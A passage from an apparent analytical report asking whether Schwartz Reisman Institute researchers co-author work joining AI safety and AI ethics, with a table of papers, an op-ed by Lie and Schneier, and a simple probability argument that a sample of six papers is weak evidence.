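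| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Duvenaud | Catastrophic risk |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Duvenaud | Present harm to users, linked to a long-term loss of control |
| White paper on trust, 2026 | Coleman, who led it | Trust in AI systems now in use |

None of the six papers is known to have been co-authored by a safety chair and one of the research leads who work mainly on ethics. The paper in *Science* by Bengio and colleagues comes closest, since it discusses both safety and ethical harms, and its co-authors McIlraith and Tegan Maharaj had each worked on both subjects. The study of Claude conversations may combine the subjects better, but Duvenaud wrote it with co-authors from outside SRI, mostly at Anthropic.

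Lie also wrote an opinion piece with Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert and visiting fellow at SRI. *The Globe and Mail* published it in April 2026 under a headline about who decides when AI is too dangerous, with reference to Anthropic's Mythos model. That question matters to both communities because it concerns dangerous systems and who is accountable for them. But the piece is not research, and Lie and Schneier both come from computer security.

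Finding no clear case among six papers is weak evidence. Suppose that one in ten papers by these people really did join the two communities. A random sample of six would then contain none about 53% of the time:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

With 50 papers, the number SRI promised its donors each year, the chance of finding none would be only about 0.5%. These six are also not a random sample, and prominent papers may differ from the rest. A good check would cover everything the two chairs and eight research leads have published since summer 2024 and look at each co-author's earlier work.

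The Schwartz Reisman Institute says the subjects of its 13 papers at the 2026 conference on fairness and accountability include alignment, privacy and the governance of algorithms. These papers would be a sensible place to start looking for collaborations between safety and ethics researchers, who might well send joint work to that conference. However, the list of subjects doesn't show whether any single paper covers more than one of them.
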